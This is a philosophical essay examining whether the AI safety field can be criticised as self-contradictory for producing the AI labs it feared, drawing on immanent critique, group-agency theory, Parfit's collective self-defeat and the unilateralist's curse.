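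Jaeggi's account may also revive the heterogeneity objection, because she individuates practices by their purposes. In *How are Bundles of Social Practices Constituted?*, Testa discusses her example of someone who flirts with the shopkeeper while buying food. Jaeggi counts one sequence of actions but two practices, shopping and flirting, because there are two purposes. By the same reasoning, a founder who wants to win the race to AGI and a campaigner who wants nobody to run it may be taking part in two different practices, in which case the critic would have two objects instead of one.

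Italo Testa objects that this multiplies practices implausibly. He thinks one practice can serve several ends, and people can take part in it without agreeing which end is the main one. Theorists still argue about whether money is chiefly a means of exchange, a unit of account or a store of value, and people use it anyway. His view seems to fit AI safety better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was meant as an alignment technique and also helped companies turn raw language models into products, so a researcher working on it was doing one job that served both ends.

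But Testa also notes that when people in a crisis state the rules of their practice, they may be inventing rules rather than uncovering ones they already followed. A critic who says today that AI safety always had a norm against founding labs could be making this mistake.

Simon Susen raises a different difficulty. If Jaeggi judges forms of life by whether they solve their problems, somebody has to decide what counts as success, and supporters of a dictatorship may say that theirs solves problems well. AI safety has a milder version of this dispute. An Anthropic employee and a campaigner for a ban could agree on the problem but not on what would solve it. The employee might count it as a success that a company with strong safety research is among the leading AI developers, while the campaigner might count the same fact as proof of failure.

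### From Hegel's unity to Marx's division

Jaeggi adopts the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's (1770–1831) idea that a thing can fall short of its own concept and still be that thing. In his example, a tyranny that does not protect life and property is a bad state, but still a state. Stahl describes a related idea in Hegel's work on knowledge, that every established way of justifying beliefs contains standards for judging itself. When people apply those standards and find a fault, they change what they do, and the standards change too. Hegel could present this as a history of progress because he assumed that a practice has a conceptual unity underneath its conflicts.

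A Hegelian history of AI safety is easy to sketch, but it can be given different endings. Yudkowsky first wanted the Singularity as fast as possible, then tried to design a benevolent AI, and then demanded that everybody stop. Each position corrects a fault in the one before it. This sequence fits Yudkowsky's own life, but the lab founders did not follow him to the last step. A Hegelian could say that they have yet to catch up. An admirer of Anthropic could instead end the same history with the people who only warned about AI learning that they had to build it.

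Karl Marx rejected Hegel's assumption of unity. On Stahl's reading, Marx thought that practices reflect relations of domination, and that the groups within them have conflicting interests, norms and self-conceptions. One group usually passes off its own view of the practice as an impartial description. Marx's critique therefore survives the objection that different people hold the two opinions, because he expects that disagreement and makes it part of his argument.

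A Marxist critic of AI safety would start with interests. Many safety researchers are tied to the labs by jobs and restrictive contracts, which give them reasons to go easy on a lab that a campaigner for a pause doesn't have. The critic would then ask whose view is treated as neutral. For instance, if newcomers learn that "working on AI safety" normally means a job at an AI company, they are learning the builders' side of the dispute as if it were simply a description of the work.

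Still, a divided practice has to be one practice. A factory's owner and its workers have opposed interests, but each needs the other to get anything made. Two groups that simply dislike each other's opinions are not connected in this way. So a Marxist critic has to show that the builders and their opponents depend on each other, and there is some evidence for this. The labs recruited from the field, and researchers outside them need access to their models. It is harder to say what a lab gets from people who want to shut it down, though Torres would answer that Yudkowsky's warnings drew future founders to the subject. (Rachel Fraser, who thinks that only agents can be at fault for incoherence, would not be satisfied even by a well-documented case of this kind.)

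Another problem with Marx's approach, Stahl argues, is that without Hegel's unity, Marx can show that a practice is contradictory and has to be overcome, but not which specific change follows from the practice itself. Marx expected the working class to know what would be better, and Stahl replies that no such unified agent has ever existed. A Marxist critic of AI safety could likewise conclude that the present arrangement can't last, but not whether the labs should be closed or put under public control.

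### Adorno and the broken promise

Theodor Adorno, a leading member of the Frankfurt School of critical theorists, tried to combine ideas from Hegel and Marx. According to Stahl, he agreed with Marx that contradictions run through the whole of society, but he also thought that critics could draw on standards of reason within it. The most important of these was the promise of autonomy, roughly the ability to direct one's own life. Adorno held that modern society raises people to expect autonomy but, as it is now organised, cannot provide it.

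The critic then finds the standard in the people a society has formed, even if its institutions never acknowledge that standard. These people don't need to agree with one another, since a society can raise the same hope in people who are otherwise opponents and then disappoint them all.

Something similar may happen on a small scale in AI safety. The field teaches young researchers that they are personally responsible for preventing a catastrophe, yet many of the jobs it can offer them are at companies that are racing. A critic in Adorno's manner would pay attention to their discomfort, including the doubts that some of Anthropic's safety staff have published. This discomfort could be evidence that the field has created a demand it cannot meet, or it could be ordinary unease about a difficult job. Stahl doubts whether Adorno's criticism still counts as immanent, because its standard comes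 from people's experience and not from the practice. He also finds Adorno's picture of social practices too bleak.

### What an explanation has to show

Marx accepts that the object of critique may contain disagreement, but he expects the critic to do more than point it out. In a passage from his commentary on Hegel's theory of the state, reproduced in the blog post *Marx on True v. Vulgar Criticism* (2020), he says Hegel's chief error is to treat contradictions as mere appearance with unity underneath. He is just as hard on the opposite mistake, "vulgar criticism", in which the critic notices that the powers in a constitution oppose one another and finds contradictions everywhere, but goes no further. He compares this to the way people once attacked the doctrine of the Trinity, by pointing out that one is not three.

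Marx says that true criticism would show how a doctrine arose in the human mind. For a constitution, it would explain why the contradictions exist and why they are necessary. A longer extract in *Marx’s Hegelian Critique of Hegel’s Philosophy of State* (2018) shows that he wanted critics to do this by studying the particular thing, not by finding Hegel's logical categories everywhere.

On its own, the joke about a "fossil fuel community" is vulgar criticism in this sense. It puts people who fear AI beside people who build it and leaves the reader to notice that something is wrong. Alexander goes further by describing the founders' motives, and Torres by saying that the founders started a race without meaning to. But a list of motives does not show that the outcome was more than a run of bad decisions.

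Stahl quotes a remark about the state that shows what kind of explanation Marx wanted. Marx says that officials have good intentions but lack the means to carry them out, and that the state cannot remove this contradiction without abolishing itself, because the state is based on it. The same might be true of a lab's safety team. Its members may sincerely want AI development to slow down, while their salaries, computing power and access to the best models all depend on the company keeping up with its rivals. If so, replacing them with more sincere people would not remove the contradiction.

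An explanation for the field as a whole would first have to show that worry about AI helped produce the labs. Perhaps the founders would have started AI companies anyway and found that talk of safety attracted money and talent. If so, the field supplied some vocabulary and some investors, and the contradiction is mostly superficial.

It would also have to show why the result keeps recurring. OpenAI's founders did not want to leave AI to DeepMind, and Anthropic's reportedly did not trust OpenAI's leaders, so one possible mechanism is distrust between careful developers. But these are only two cases, and both involve ambitious people who might have quarrelled over something else. A good explanation should also cover people who felt the same distrust but did not start a rival, such as MIRI's leaders, who came to think very badly of OpenAI and responded with warnings.

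A critic who follows Marx also has to explain why the same fears lead some people to found labs and others to demand that governments close them, and what keeps these builders and opponents in one field. The idea of "immanent metacritique" in Stahl's book suggests one place to look. As Procyshyn describes it, people have the right convictions, but the processes that turn those convictions into institutions are not rationally acceptable. In AI safety, the conviction might be that somebody careful should understand these systems before they become dangerous. The critic would then examine the process that turned this conviction into companies with investors and competitors, when it might have produced a public laboratory or an international agency.

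An immanent critic may see a necessary connection where there was only a coincidence. According to Susen, Jaeggi accepts that the contradictions such a critic describes are partly there already and partly the critic's own construction. The best protection is to ask what would have happened without AI safety. If other companies would have built the same systems at the same time, then AI safety failed to prevent the race but did not cause it. The blogger henryaj, who thinks that effective altruists helped to build what they feared, admits that nobody knows what would have happened without them.

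## Can a group be at fault for inconsistency if it is not an agent?

A critic who explains why people who fear AI keep founding AI companies has shown where the field's contradiction comes from, but not that the field is at fault for it. A person who contradicts herself has plainly made a mistake, but it is less obvious that a group that contradicts itself has made one. Philosophers often approach this question through a puzzle about voting.

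### The discursive dilemma

A group can hold inconsistent views even when each of its members is consistent. Moen's *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021) sets out the simplest case, taken from Christian List and Philip Pettit, two leading defenders of the idea that some groups are agents. Three people consider a statement p, a statement q, and the link "if p, then q". A accepts all three. B accepts p but rejects the link and q. C accepts the link but rejects p and q.

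Each member's beliefs are consistent. B thinks that p is true but doesn't lead to q, and C thinks that p would lead to q but is false. Yet most members accept p, most accept that p would lead to q, and most reject q. If the group believes whatever most of its members believe, it accepts two premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

This can happen because different people make up each majority. Only A accepts both premises, so only A has to accept the conclusion. In a large group, the share who have to accept it can be even smaller. If 60 per cent of the members accept p and 60 per cent accept the link, as few as 20 per cent may accept both, and the other 80 per cent can reject q without inconsistency.

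List and Pettit proved that majority voting is not the only rule with this problem. They considered every possible rule for turning members' judgements on connected questions into judgements of the group, and asked whether any of them could meet four conditions:

- The rule works for any consistent set of views that the members might hold.
- It gives the group a consistent view on every question.
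- It gives every member's judgements equal weight.
- It settles each question only by what the members think about that question, and does so in the same way for all questions.

No rule meets all four. Pettit named this the discursive dilemma, since it arises when people come together to form a collective view.

Every way to avoid inconsistency has a drawback. A group could adopt a view only when a large majority shares it. With k statements to decide, a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. For three statements, the threshold is more than two thirds, so fewer than a third of the members can disagree with any one of the group's views. The people who disagree with at least one of the three therefore can't include every member. At least one member must agree with the group about everything, and since her views are consistent, so are the group's. But such a group will often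 reach no view at all. A, B and C would decide nothing, because their majorities are all exactly two thirds.

The group could also give some members more weight than others, but it would then lose some of what the rest know. List and Pettit prefer to relax the last condition and let the answers to some questions settle others. For example, a committee might vote on the premises and then accept whatever conclusion follows, even if most members reject it. Two committees whose members hold identical opinions could therefore reach different views by following different procedures. This is a large part of why List and Pettit think we can't understand some groups just by listing what their members believe.

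### Three factions vote on whether to build

The same pattern fits the dispute about labs well. In a hypothetical version, AI safety consists of three factions of equal size, all much tidier than anything in the historical record.

| Faction | Companies will build advanced AI soon regardless | If so, safety-minded people should build it | Safety-minded people should build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
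| Abstainers | Yes | No | No |
| Stoppers | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The Builders reason as Anthropic does when it defends its bet. The Abstainers also expect somebody to build advanced AI soon, but they think one more careful company would only make the others hurry. The Stoppers believe governments can still prevent it. They admit that if nothing could prevent it, they would rather see careful people in front than careless ones.

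In this imaginary field, different majorities believe that advanced AI is coming anyway, that safety-minded people should build it if it is, and that they should not build it. A critic who saw these results in a survey might well suspect muddle or hypocrisy, but no individual respondent would be guilty of either.

So the discursive dilemma gives the critic a partial reply to the heterogeneity objection, which treats disagreement and contradiction as separate. Disagreement between consistent people can leave a group with contradictory judgements, provided that the group has judgements at all.

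But it doesn't give her the charge that critics actually make. They complain that AI safety warned against building dangerous AI and then built it, not that it accepted two premises and rejected a conclusion. To get this charge from the example, we have to add that the Builders lose the vote and found a lab anyway, so that two factions condemn what the third has done. A critic who says that the field built what it condemned is attributing both the majority's opinion and the minority's act to the whole field. List and Pettit's result doesn't support doing that.

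If a hospital's ethics committee votes against an operation and one member performs it anyway, she has disobeyed the committee, but the committee hasn't contradicted itself. We would call the committee inconsistent if it had authorised her to operate, or had paid for the operation after voting against it. A critic who accuses AI safety of contradicting itself therefore needs evidence that the field authorised or supported the founding of AI labs. Showing that some people in the field opposed labs while others founded them isn't enough.

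A real committee would also have had to choose a voting procedure. If the three factions voted on the premises and acted on what followed, they would found a lab that two of them oppose. If they voted only on whether to found the lab, they would not found it, and they would have to explain how that decision fits with the premises most of them accept. AI safety never had to choose between these procedures because it never held such a vote.

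### A panel and a poll

Fraser uses two cases from List and Pettit to argue that the same pattern of votes can be a fault in one group and harmless in another. In the first, a government asks a panel of experts for advice on global warming. The panel has to judge whether the world's carbon emissions from fossil fuels exceed 6,500 million metric tons a year, whether emissions above that level would warm the planet by at least 1.5°C over the next three decades, and whether that much warming will occur. The experts split as A, B and C did. In the second, a pollster asks members of the public the same questions and gets the same split.

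Fraser's intuition is that the panel is irrational, because it ought not to believe what it does. Nothing about the poll seems objectionable to her, as long as each respondent is consistent.

Most people will probably agree. A government couldn't act on the panel's report, but a newspaper could print the poll without anybody having to resolve the inconsistency. Likewise, if the Builders, Abstainers and Stoppers had filled in a questionnaire at a conference, the inconsistency in their answers would only be a curiosity. They would have to resolve it if they were the trustees of a new institute and had to decide by Friday how to spend its endowment.

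Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, gives another example. A television station asks three viewers whether it should show Olympic diving in place of either *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Most want the diving, but most also want to keep *Game of Thrones*, and most want to keep *Mad Men*. The station can't satisfy all three majorities, but the viewers have merely disagreed, because each majority is a different pair of them. Townsend then imagines that the viewers pool their money and buy the station. Their opinions haven't changed, but the conflict between the majorities is now their problem, because they have to set the schedule.

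He also notices that the same reasoning could excuse a court. When three judges produce this pattern, their court seems to have contradicted itself, yet a different pair makes up each majority there too. Anyone who calls the court irrational has apparently already assumed that it is something more than its judges. The contrast between the panel and the poll is good evidence about how we judge groups, but we need some independent way of telling which groups are agents.

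### Which groups in AI safety are agents?

As Moen explains, List and Pettit think of groups as individuals organised in a certain way, and they borrow their test for agency from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. By this test, something is an agent if the best way to explain and predict its behaviour is to treat it as having beliefs and desires and acting on them rationally. A group can meet the test only if its members can act on its behalf, its attitudes are consistent with one another, and it is reasonably good at forming true beliefs from the evidence it has.

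Nobody meets these requirements perfectly, so it may be more useful to ask whether a group has some means of noticing and correcting its inconsistencies. Townsend describes one that Pettit favours, the straw vote. Members take a non-binding vote on each question, check whether the results are consistent, and then vote on which to revise.

People can also share a purpose without forming a new agent. Townsend sets out Pettit's conditions for a joint intention: each person intends that they promote some purpose together, each intends to do her part, each does so because she believes that the others intend the same, and all of this is out in the open. Four friends who carry a piano upstairs meet these conditions, but nobody would attribute beliefs about pianos to the group itself.

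The results for AI safety look roughly like this:

| Group | Shared project | A way to settle its view | Someone who can act for it | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab | Yes | Executives and a board decide | Yes | Yes |
| A foundation | Yes | Trustees or senior staff decide | Yes | Yes |
| An online forum | Loosely | None, though votes may rank posts | Only for the website, not for its users | No |
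| The whole field | In part | None | No | No |

A lab can have a single position while its staff disagree. The safety staff who have published doubts about Anthropic did not speak for it, so their doubts don't make the company inconsistent with its official defence of building AI. It would be inconsistent if it had two official policies that could not both be carried out. A foundation can be inconsistent in much the same way. It was fair to ask how Open Philanthropy's record grant to OpenAI fitted its official focus on AI risk, because one organisation had decided on both.

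On a forum such as LessWrong, a post arguing for closing the labs and a post defending work at one may both be popular. As with an opinion poll, their popularity reflects the views of individual users rather than a position held by the forum. The organisation that runs the site could contradict itself in its moderation policy, but that would be a complaint about the organisation rather than the forum's users.

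The field as a whole is harder to classify than the table suggests. Fraser says the panel differs from the poll because its members are committed to a "thick shared project". AI safety might have such a project, although capitalism does not. Its members say they are working to prevent the same disaster, and many consider what others in the field are already doing when they choose jobs. Daniel Filan even said "we" when he talked about the community's mistakes.

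By that criterion alone, the field could count as something close to an agent. But its members share less of a project when it comes to labs. People who want a ban on advanced AI don't think the founder of a new lab is doing her part, and she knows it. The field also has no way to turn its members' opinions into a decision. Mathematics doesn't either, though it has journals, prizes and famous unsolved problems. AI safety is therefore clearly not an agent on List and Pettit's test, which seems the better test when the field is charged with acting against its own judgement.

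The AI safety field could become an agent. Townsend tentatively suggests that whether a group is an agent may depend partly on whether outsiders recognise it as one. He compares this to the idea, defended by some theorists, that people become trustworthy because others trust them. If governments began to consult "the AI safety community" as if it had a position, the community might have to appoint somebody to state one and agree on what that person should say. Critics who address the field as a single body may be pushing it slightly in that direction. But talking about something as an agent can't be enough to make it one, since journalists call the stock market nervous and it is still not an agent.

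Moen would make the opposite objection to the table, that labs and foundations aren't agents either. He argues that List and Pettit's case depends on members voting sincerely, which they often have reason not to do. Suppose that the Builders, Abstainers and Stoppers form a board, which votes on the premises and then does what the accepted ones imply. If they all vote sincerely, the board founds a lab. The Abstainers don't want one, so they vote against the premise that companies will build advanced AI soon regardless, although they believe it. The premise then fails by two factions to one, so nothing commits the board to founding a lab, and it officially rejects a claim that two of its three factions believe.

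To understand how that happened, we have to look at what the members wanted. Treating the board as having a mind of its own only leaves us wondering why it ignored the evidence. Moen adds that no voting procedure can guarantee sincerity. He may well be right that members' motives better explain what boards do, and that matters to anyone who reads a lab's policy as a simple report of what its leaders believe. But directors' tactical voting is a poor defence for a company that publishes something false, because the company has still published it.

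### Fraser's argument against immanent critique

For Fraser, the question about agents decides whether immanent critique can work at all. She thinks it has to meet three requirements at once:

- It must not rely on external standards. The authority of the critic's principles has to come from something particular to the society she is criticising, and not from moral truths that hold everywhere.
- It must show that something ought to be different. It isn't enough to show that a norm has a history, or that a supposedly neutral practice serves an elite.
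- It must be about society, so its targets are large systems such as capitalism and not individuals.

Immanent critics look for self-defeating norms, and Fraser asks why such a norm should count as a fault. She begins with an individual. A man resolves to revise his beliefs by a standard rule of probability, and the resolution makes him so nervous that he can no longer follow the rule. Like the insomniac, he adopted the norm because he wanted to satisfy it, and adopting it prevents him from doing so. That is irrational, so something is wrong with what he has done.

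Fraser thinks the same cannot be said of a society. Marxist critics argue that capitalism's drive to accumulate undermines the work of raising and caring for people, on which accumulation depends. On Fraser's view, the comparison fails because capitalism did not adopt a norm of accumulation in order to satisfy it. Societies acquire their norms in many ways, and saying that a society aims at something sounds like a metaphor.

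A system doesn't necessarily aim at what it normally produces, though a critic might reply that it does. A car's engine normally produces heat, but it also contains a cooling system that keeps the heat down, and nobody thinks the engine is incoherent. The reply also undermines one of the critics' favourite examples, the society that promises everyone a place through work but regularly produces unemployment. If a society aims at what it normally produces, it is hard to see how this one could ever have aimed at work for everyone.

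Even if we grant that societies have aims, the critic still has to show that they ought to be coherent. Fraser uses the panel and the poll to argue that demands for coherence have authority only over agents. Capitalism looks to her more like an ecosystem than like a corporation or a club, so it does nothing wrong merely by being contradictory. She admits that she has no conclusive argument against the view that social systems are agents, but points out that a critic who relies on it will persuade only people who already accept a rather strange view of society. Hegel accepted something like it, because he thought that social life had a sort of mind that did not depend on what individuals were conscious of. Fraser suspects that his successors still need the idea, though few of them would defend it.

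If she is right, AI safety can include both people who speed AI up and people who slow it down without being incoherent, just as a car can have both an accelerator and a brake. A critic could still condemn the field for any harm it causes, but not for contradicting itself.

Fraser's conclusion doesn't protect everyone in the field from the charge of inconsistency, because a founder who broke his own promise is an agent, and so is a lab. She considers a critic who retreats to individuals by arguing that a contradictory society makes its citizens contradictory. She replies that such a critique is hardly social any more, and that a group can be inconsistent while its members are not, as the panel shows. Her reply is a serious problem for a theorist of capitalism, but Émile Torres, who names Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, would probably be content with a critique of individuals. That critique would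 not support everything Torres says about the movements they belong to.

### Irrational groups without agents

Fraser's argument has a gap, because being an agent is only one of several ways the panel differs from the poll. For example, the panel, unlike the people polled, has to give its conclusions to a government.

Szigeti (2014), in *Why Change the Subject?*, shows how we could judge a committee irrational without calling it an agent. He discusses a three-member university committee that must decide whether to give a candidate tenure, which requires excellence in research, teaching and service. Each member thinks she falls short in just one of these areas, but it is a different area for each member. For each area, a majority therefore finds her excellent, yet no member thinks she should get tenure.

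If the committee goes by the members' votes on tenure itself, it turns down a candidate who, by its own count, meets every requirement. If it goes by the three separate votes, it gives her tenure against the wishes of all its members. According to Szigeti, voting on the premises keeps the committee consistent but lets whoever decides which questions count as premises manipulate the result, while voting on the conclusion at least respects a unanimous decision.

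Szigeti agrees with List and Pettit that a group's attitudes can be irrational, and that this need not be due to any irrationality in its members. But he thinks only individuals reason, so the group can't have reasoned badly. It ends up irrational when individuals fail to consider how their views will combine with other people's. Individuals therefore have two kinds of reason, some about their own attitudes and some about the group's.

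Szigeti is more convincing than Fraser on the narrow question of whether coherence applies only to agents. He can explain why the committee's inconsistency matters without giving the committee a mind, because its members have to make a decision together and should have considered how their votes would add up. He can also explain why the poll's inconsistency doesn't matter, since the people who answered it had no reason to think about one another. Fraser's two cases fit his account as well as they fit hers.

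This doesn't get the critic of capitalism very far, because most people living under capitalism are more like the people in the poll. But people in AI safety may owe each other a little more thought. Someone about to found a lab to make AI safer has good reason to ask what will happen when her company joins the existing ones, and how their founders will respond. If she never asked, we can criticise her without claiming that AI safety is an agent. But her fault is carelessness, and she could be careless in this way without contradicting herself or anyone else.

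### Where the critic's standard comes from

Fraser has another argument, which would apply even if social systems were agents. Suppose someone adopts, for no reason, the rule that he must never wear matching socks, and one morning he puts on a matching pair without thinking. Fraser says the man has no reason to take them off. He only has a reason not to both endorse the rule and break it, and he can satisfy that just as well by dropping the rule.

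He ought not to endorse the rule without satisfying it. But this and the fact that he endorses the rule don't imply that he ought to satisfy it. That would follow only if he ought to endorse the rule in the first place. Fraser uses the example against Titus Stahl, who holds that a community's commitment to a norm always gives it some reason, however weak, to conform.

She seems right about the logic, but this helps the labs less than one might expect, because "Don't build a machine that could kill everyone before you know how to control it" isn't an arbitrary rule. There are excellent reasons to endorse it, chiefly to prevent deaths, and they hold whether or not anyone in AI safety accepts them. A critic who relies on those reasons is appealing to an external standard, though one her targets share. That may disappoint Stahl and other theorists of immanent critique, but it need not disappoint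 a critic who just wants the labs to change course.

Fraser raises the same difficulty for critics who say that contradictions are bad because of their effects, such as making a society unstable. Their objection is then to the instability, and they have to say why it is wrong. In AI safety the answer isn't obvious, because some of the field's members would regard it as progress if its contradictions led its factions to split permanently.

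Perhaps the standard comes with the practice. Anyone who plays chess can be criticized for not trying to checkmate the opponent, because trying to do so is part of playing chess. Similarly, one might say that anyone who does AI safety can be criticized for making AI more dangerous. Fraser answers with the philosopher David Enoch's argument that the rules of a practice matter only to people who have some reason to take part in it. Someone who wants a paperweight, for example, needn't care which toaster makes better toast.

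Fraser considers a reply she finds in Rahel Jaeggi's work, that we can't walk away from our social roles as we can from a game. She doesn't think this helps, because being stuck in a role doesn't make its rules right. The handmaids in Margaret Atwood's novel can't leave their role, but they do nothing wrong when they resist it. The reply is even weaker for AI safety, because people choose to join the field and can leave it. A founder accused of failing at AI safety can say that his company is doing something else. He might lose recruits and donors who came for the safety work, but he would have answered the charge.

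In *The Mechanics of Critique*, O'Connor tries to answer Fraser directly by arguing that we shouldn't judge social contradictions on the model of an individual's practical rationality. If he is right, it doesn't matter that societies are unlike her nervous man. He thinks a critique gets its force from the practical interests of people living in a particular social system at a particular time. He sees the critic's job as finding morally loaded words that fit the system and lead people to see it differently and act, not as measuring facts against principles.

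The word "race" could serve as an example, though it isn't his. Calling what the labs are doing a race means that each lab hurries because the others do, and that a lab that stopped alone would probably lose. If that description is accurate, the labs' employees have a reason to seek an agreement between labs, even if no one has settled whether the field is an agent.

O'Connor is surely right that a social system can be bad in ways that have nothing to do with an individual's incoherence. But Fraser never denied it. She denies that the contradiction itself is the fault, and someone who objects to the race can agree with her. Nor do people's interests all pull in one direction. A safety researcher at a lab has an interest in surviving and an interest in keeping her job, and O'Connor needs some reason to count one above the other. Fraser could then ask where that reason gets its authority. On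 the origin of the critic's standard, her challenge still looks difficult to meet. (The question is a live one on both sides. Livia von Samson, a doctoral student whom Jaeggi and Fraser supervise, published a paper in 2025 under the title *Is Immanent Critique Possible?*)

Fraser suggests some less ambitious ways for the tradition to continue. A critic could stick to evaluation, as when we call a knife blunt. But evaluation alone doesn't settle what to do. An assassin who learns that she is a bad shot still doesn't know whether to take shooting lessons, since that depends on whether she ought to be an assassin at all. Fraser finds it most promising to keep the technique of finding self-defeating norms without making any special claim about where the technique's authority comes from.

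This would help the critics of AI safety. They would only need to show that worry about AI helped produce the race, since a catastrophe would be bad whether or not it contradicted the field's ideals.

### Is consistency worth wanting?

In *Wie immanent ist die immanente Kritik?* (How immanent is immanent critique?), Weißmann (2017) doubts the assumption, shared by both sides so far, that consistency is good, at least for the right kind of group. He argues that Jaeggi, Stahl and their fellow theorist Axel Honneth promise to judge institutions only by the institutions' own norms, but then bring in others. Some are specific, such as economic equality, and some are more abstract, such as the ability to learn. The most basic one, which he thinks every immanent critique needs, is that a social institution should be free of contradictions.

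One might answer that AI safety already holds the ideal of consistency, since many people in the field are rationalists, who care about consistent beliefs more than most people do. But they care about consistency within one person's beliefs, and don't usually think that a community should have only one opinion. So Weißmann's point holds against a critic who wants the whole field to be consistent, because that demand comes from the critic. It has less force when the critic's target is a lab. A company that publishes a safety policy invites other people to rely on it, and they can't do that if another of its policies contradicts it.

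Weißmann also draws on a tradition in sociology that treats contradictions as solutions as well as problems. On his view, how much contradiction is good for an institution depends above all on its surroundings, and we have to look at both the benefits and the drawbacks to find out. We can easily imagine benefits for AI safety. Labs might listen only to people who accept that the labs are going to build advanced AI, while legislators might trust only people who have never taken a lab's money. A field with only one of these groups would then be ignored by either the labs or the legislators, and it needs to persuade both. To find out whether anything like this has happened, we would need cases in which a lab changed its plans because of safety people on its staff, or a legislature acted because of campaigners outside the labs.

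Even then, what is good for the field may not be good for anyone else. If a race between AI labs made more people afraid of AI, AI safety would probably gain members, donations and attention, even if some of its own members had started the race. Weißmann's kind of analysis could count these gains as a benefit to the institution. But the people who joined AI safety to prevent a catastrophe would presumably want to know whether a catastrophe had become less likely.

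## Can disagreement itself produce the outcome that everyone wanted to avoid?

If worry about AI helped produce the race between labs, the fault may lie in advice that worried people followed. The advice that best fits the history of the labs is that if somebody will build powerful AI anyway, careful people should build it first. A critic can argue that several groups who distrusted one another each followed this advice, and together created the race they had feared. This criticism doesn't depend on whether AI safety is an agent, because separate groups can follow the same advice without agreeing on much else.

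### A norm that leads to its own violation

In Fraser's meritocracy, nobody has to cheat for the ideal to defeat itself. The norm about building AI may be self-undermining in the same way. Suppose that two groups adopt it. Each thinks itself careful and the other not quite careful enough, so each starts a lab. Testing takes time, and a lab that tests for longer than its rival will probably finish second. Both therefore test less than they meant to. Whichever lab wins, the people who built the first powerful AI were not careful, and that violates the norm. (If the labs had hurried without neglecting safety, they would have satisfied the norm, however unpleasant the race.)

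The norm applies only if somebody will build powerful AI anyway, but each new lab founded on it also makes that more likely. In 2010 a founder had to guess whether anybody else would seriously try, and by 2020 she could point to DeepMind and OpenAI.

Immanent critics usually look for more than a norm that happened to turn out badly. As Fraser describes the tradition, the self-defeating norm has to be essential to the thing criticised, so that minor changes won't remove the problem. The labs can reasonably reply that a single careful lab with no rivals could follow the norm without difficulty, and that two labs that trusted each other could merge. The problem seems to come from distrust, which people could in principle overcome.

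But the norm doesn't define who counts as careful. Founders have to judge this for themselves, and few expect to run their companies recklessly. Distrust exists in most industries, but under this norm, anyone who loses faith in the leading lab can see starting a competitor as the right response.

### Parfit on collective self-defeat

The philosopher Derek Parfit gives a stricter definition in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A theory gives people aims, and a person follows it successfully if she chooses the available act that best achieves the aims it gives her. The theory is directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone in a group follows it successfully, they will achieve the aims it gives each of them less well than if none of them had.

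In one of his examples, two parents can't communicate. Each can save her own child from some harm, or save the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. If both save their own, both children suffer the greater harm. Neither parent has miscalculated, since each did the best she could for her own child, whatever the other did.

Whether the labs are like the parents depends on what the founders wanted. Suppose they all just wanted humanity to avoid a catastrophe. Parfit shows that a theory which gives everyone the same aim can't be directly self-defeating, because people who bring about the best outcome must each have followed the theory. But they can also each follow it and miss the best outcome. If one lab is racing, the best thing another can do for humanity may be to race more carefully, even though it would be better if both stopped. Parfit says that in such cases the theory fails to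 direct people towards the best outcome, but doesn't direct them away from it.

Suppose instead that each group wanted to be the one that built AI safely. Their aims would then differ, as the parents' do. Each may improve its own chances by hurrying, whatever the other does, but if both hurry, neither gains an advantage and both become less safe.

Even then, the fit is imperfect. Parfit's strict cases require that neither side's choice affects the other's, and he doubts that this was true of most of the US-Soviet arms race. He thinks it might have held for secret research, but not for producing or deploying weapons, where each side could see what the other was doing and faced the same decisions repeatedly. Labs also watch one another closely, so a lab that slows down may influence what its rivals do next year and can't assume that its restraint will be wasted.

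The founders may also simply have been mistaken. Discussing Parfit's book in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, Adams (1989) explains that self-defeat is direct when it comes from doing what a theory recommends, and indirect when it comes from trying to. If OpenAI's launch made a catastrophe more likely, founders who wanted to prevent one were trying to follow the norm and failing. Critics of the labs mostly describe this indirect kind. Parfit doesn't think indirect self-defeat refutes a moral theory, since the theory may still be right about what we should aim at. But "careful people should build it first" is practical advice about how to achieve an aim. If people who try to follow such advice tend to make matters worse, that is a good reason to stop giving it.

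### One mistaken group is enough

Even groups that share an aim and care only about the common good can act too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who could each take a step that would affect everyone. Each judges for herself whether the step would do good, and takes it if she thinks it would. If the step is harmful, only one person has to misjudge it as good for the harm to happen.

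A harmful project can be likely to go ahead even if each group usually judges it correctly. Let p be the chance that any one group wrongly judges the project to be good, and N the number of groups. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one group builds it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a 20 per cent chance of error per group, that is about 67 per cent for five groups and 89 per cent for ten.

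The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less.

Bostrom and colleagues' possible examples include Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium might produce an enormously powerful explosion. He vowed to tell nobody, but when war broke out he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's own project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. Bostrom and colleagues don't say he was wrong to speak, but his reasoning is close to that of a lab founder who thinks a dangerous rival is already at work.

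Two assumptions behind the 67 per cent are doubtful for AI safety. One is that errors are independent. People in the field read the same books and go to the same conferences, so they may make the same mistakes. If all five groups always judged alike, the chance that anybody would build would fall to 20 per cent, but if one group built, all five would. A race requires at least two groups to build, and the chance of that is about 26 per cent with independent errors and 20 per cent with identical ones. Shared opinions would therefore make a race slightly less likely, but many more groups would take part if one happened.

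The other assumption is that the value of the step doesn't depend on who takes it. A founder who thinks her lab would be safer than Google rejects this assumption. The calculation still works if each group instead asks whether adding its own lab would help. If all these labs would in fact do harm, one founder who overestimates her own lab is still enough to cause it.

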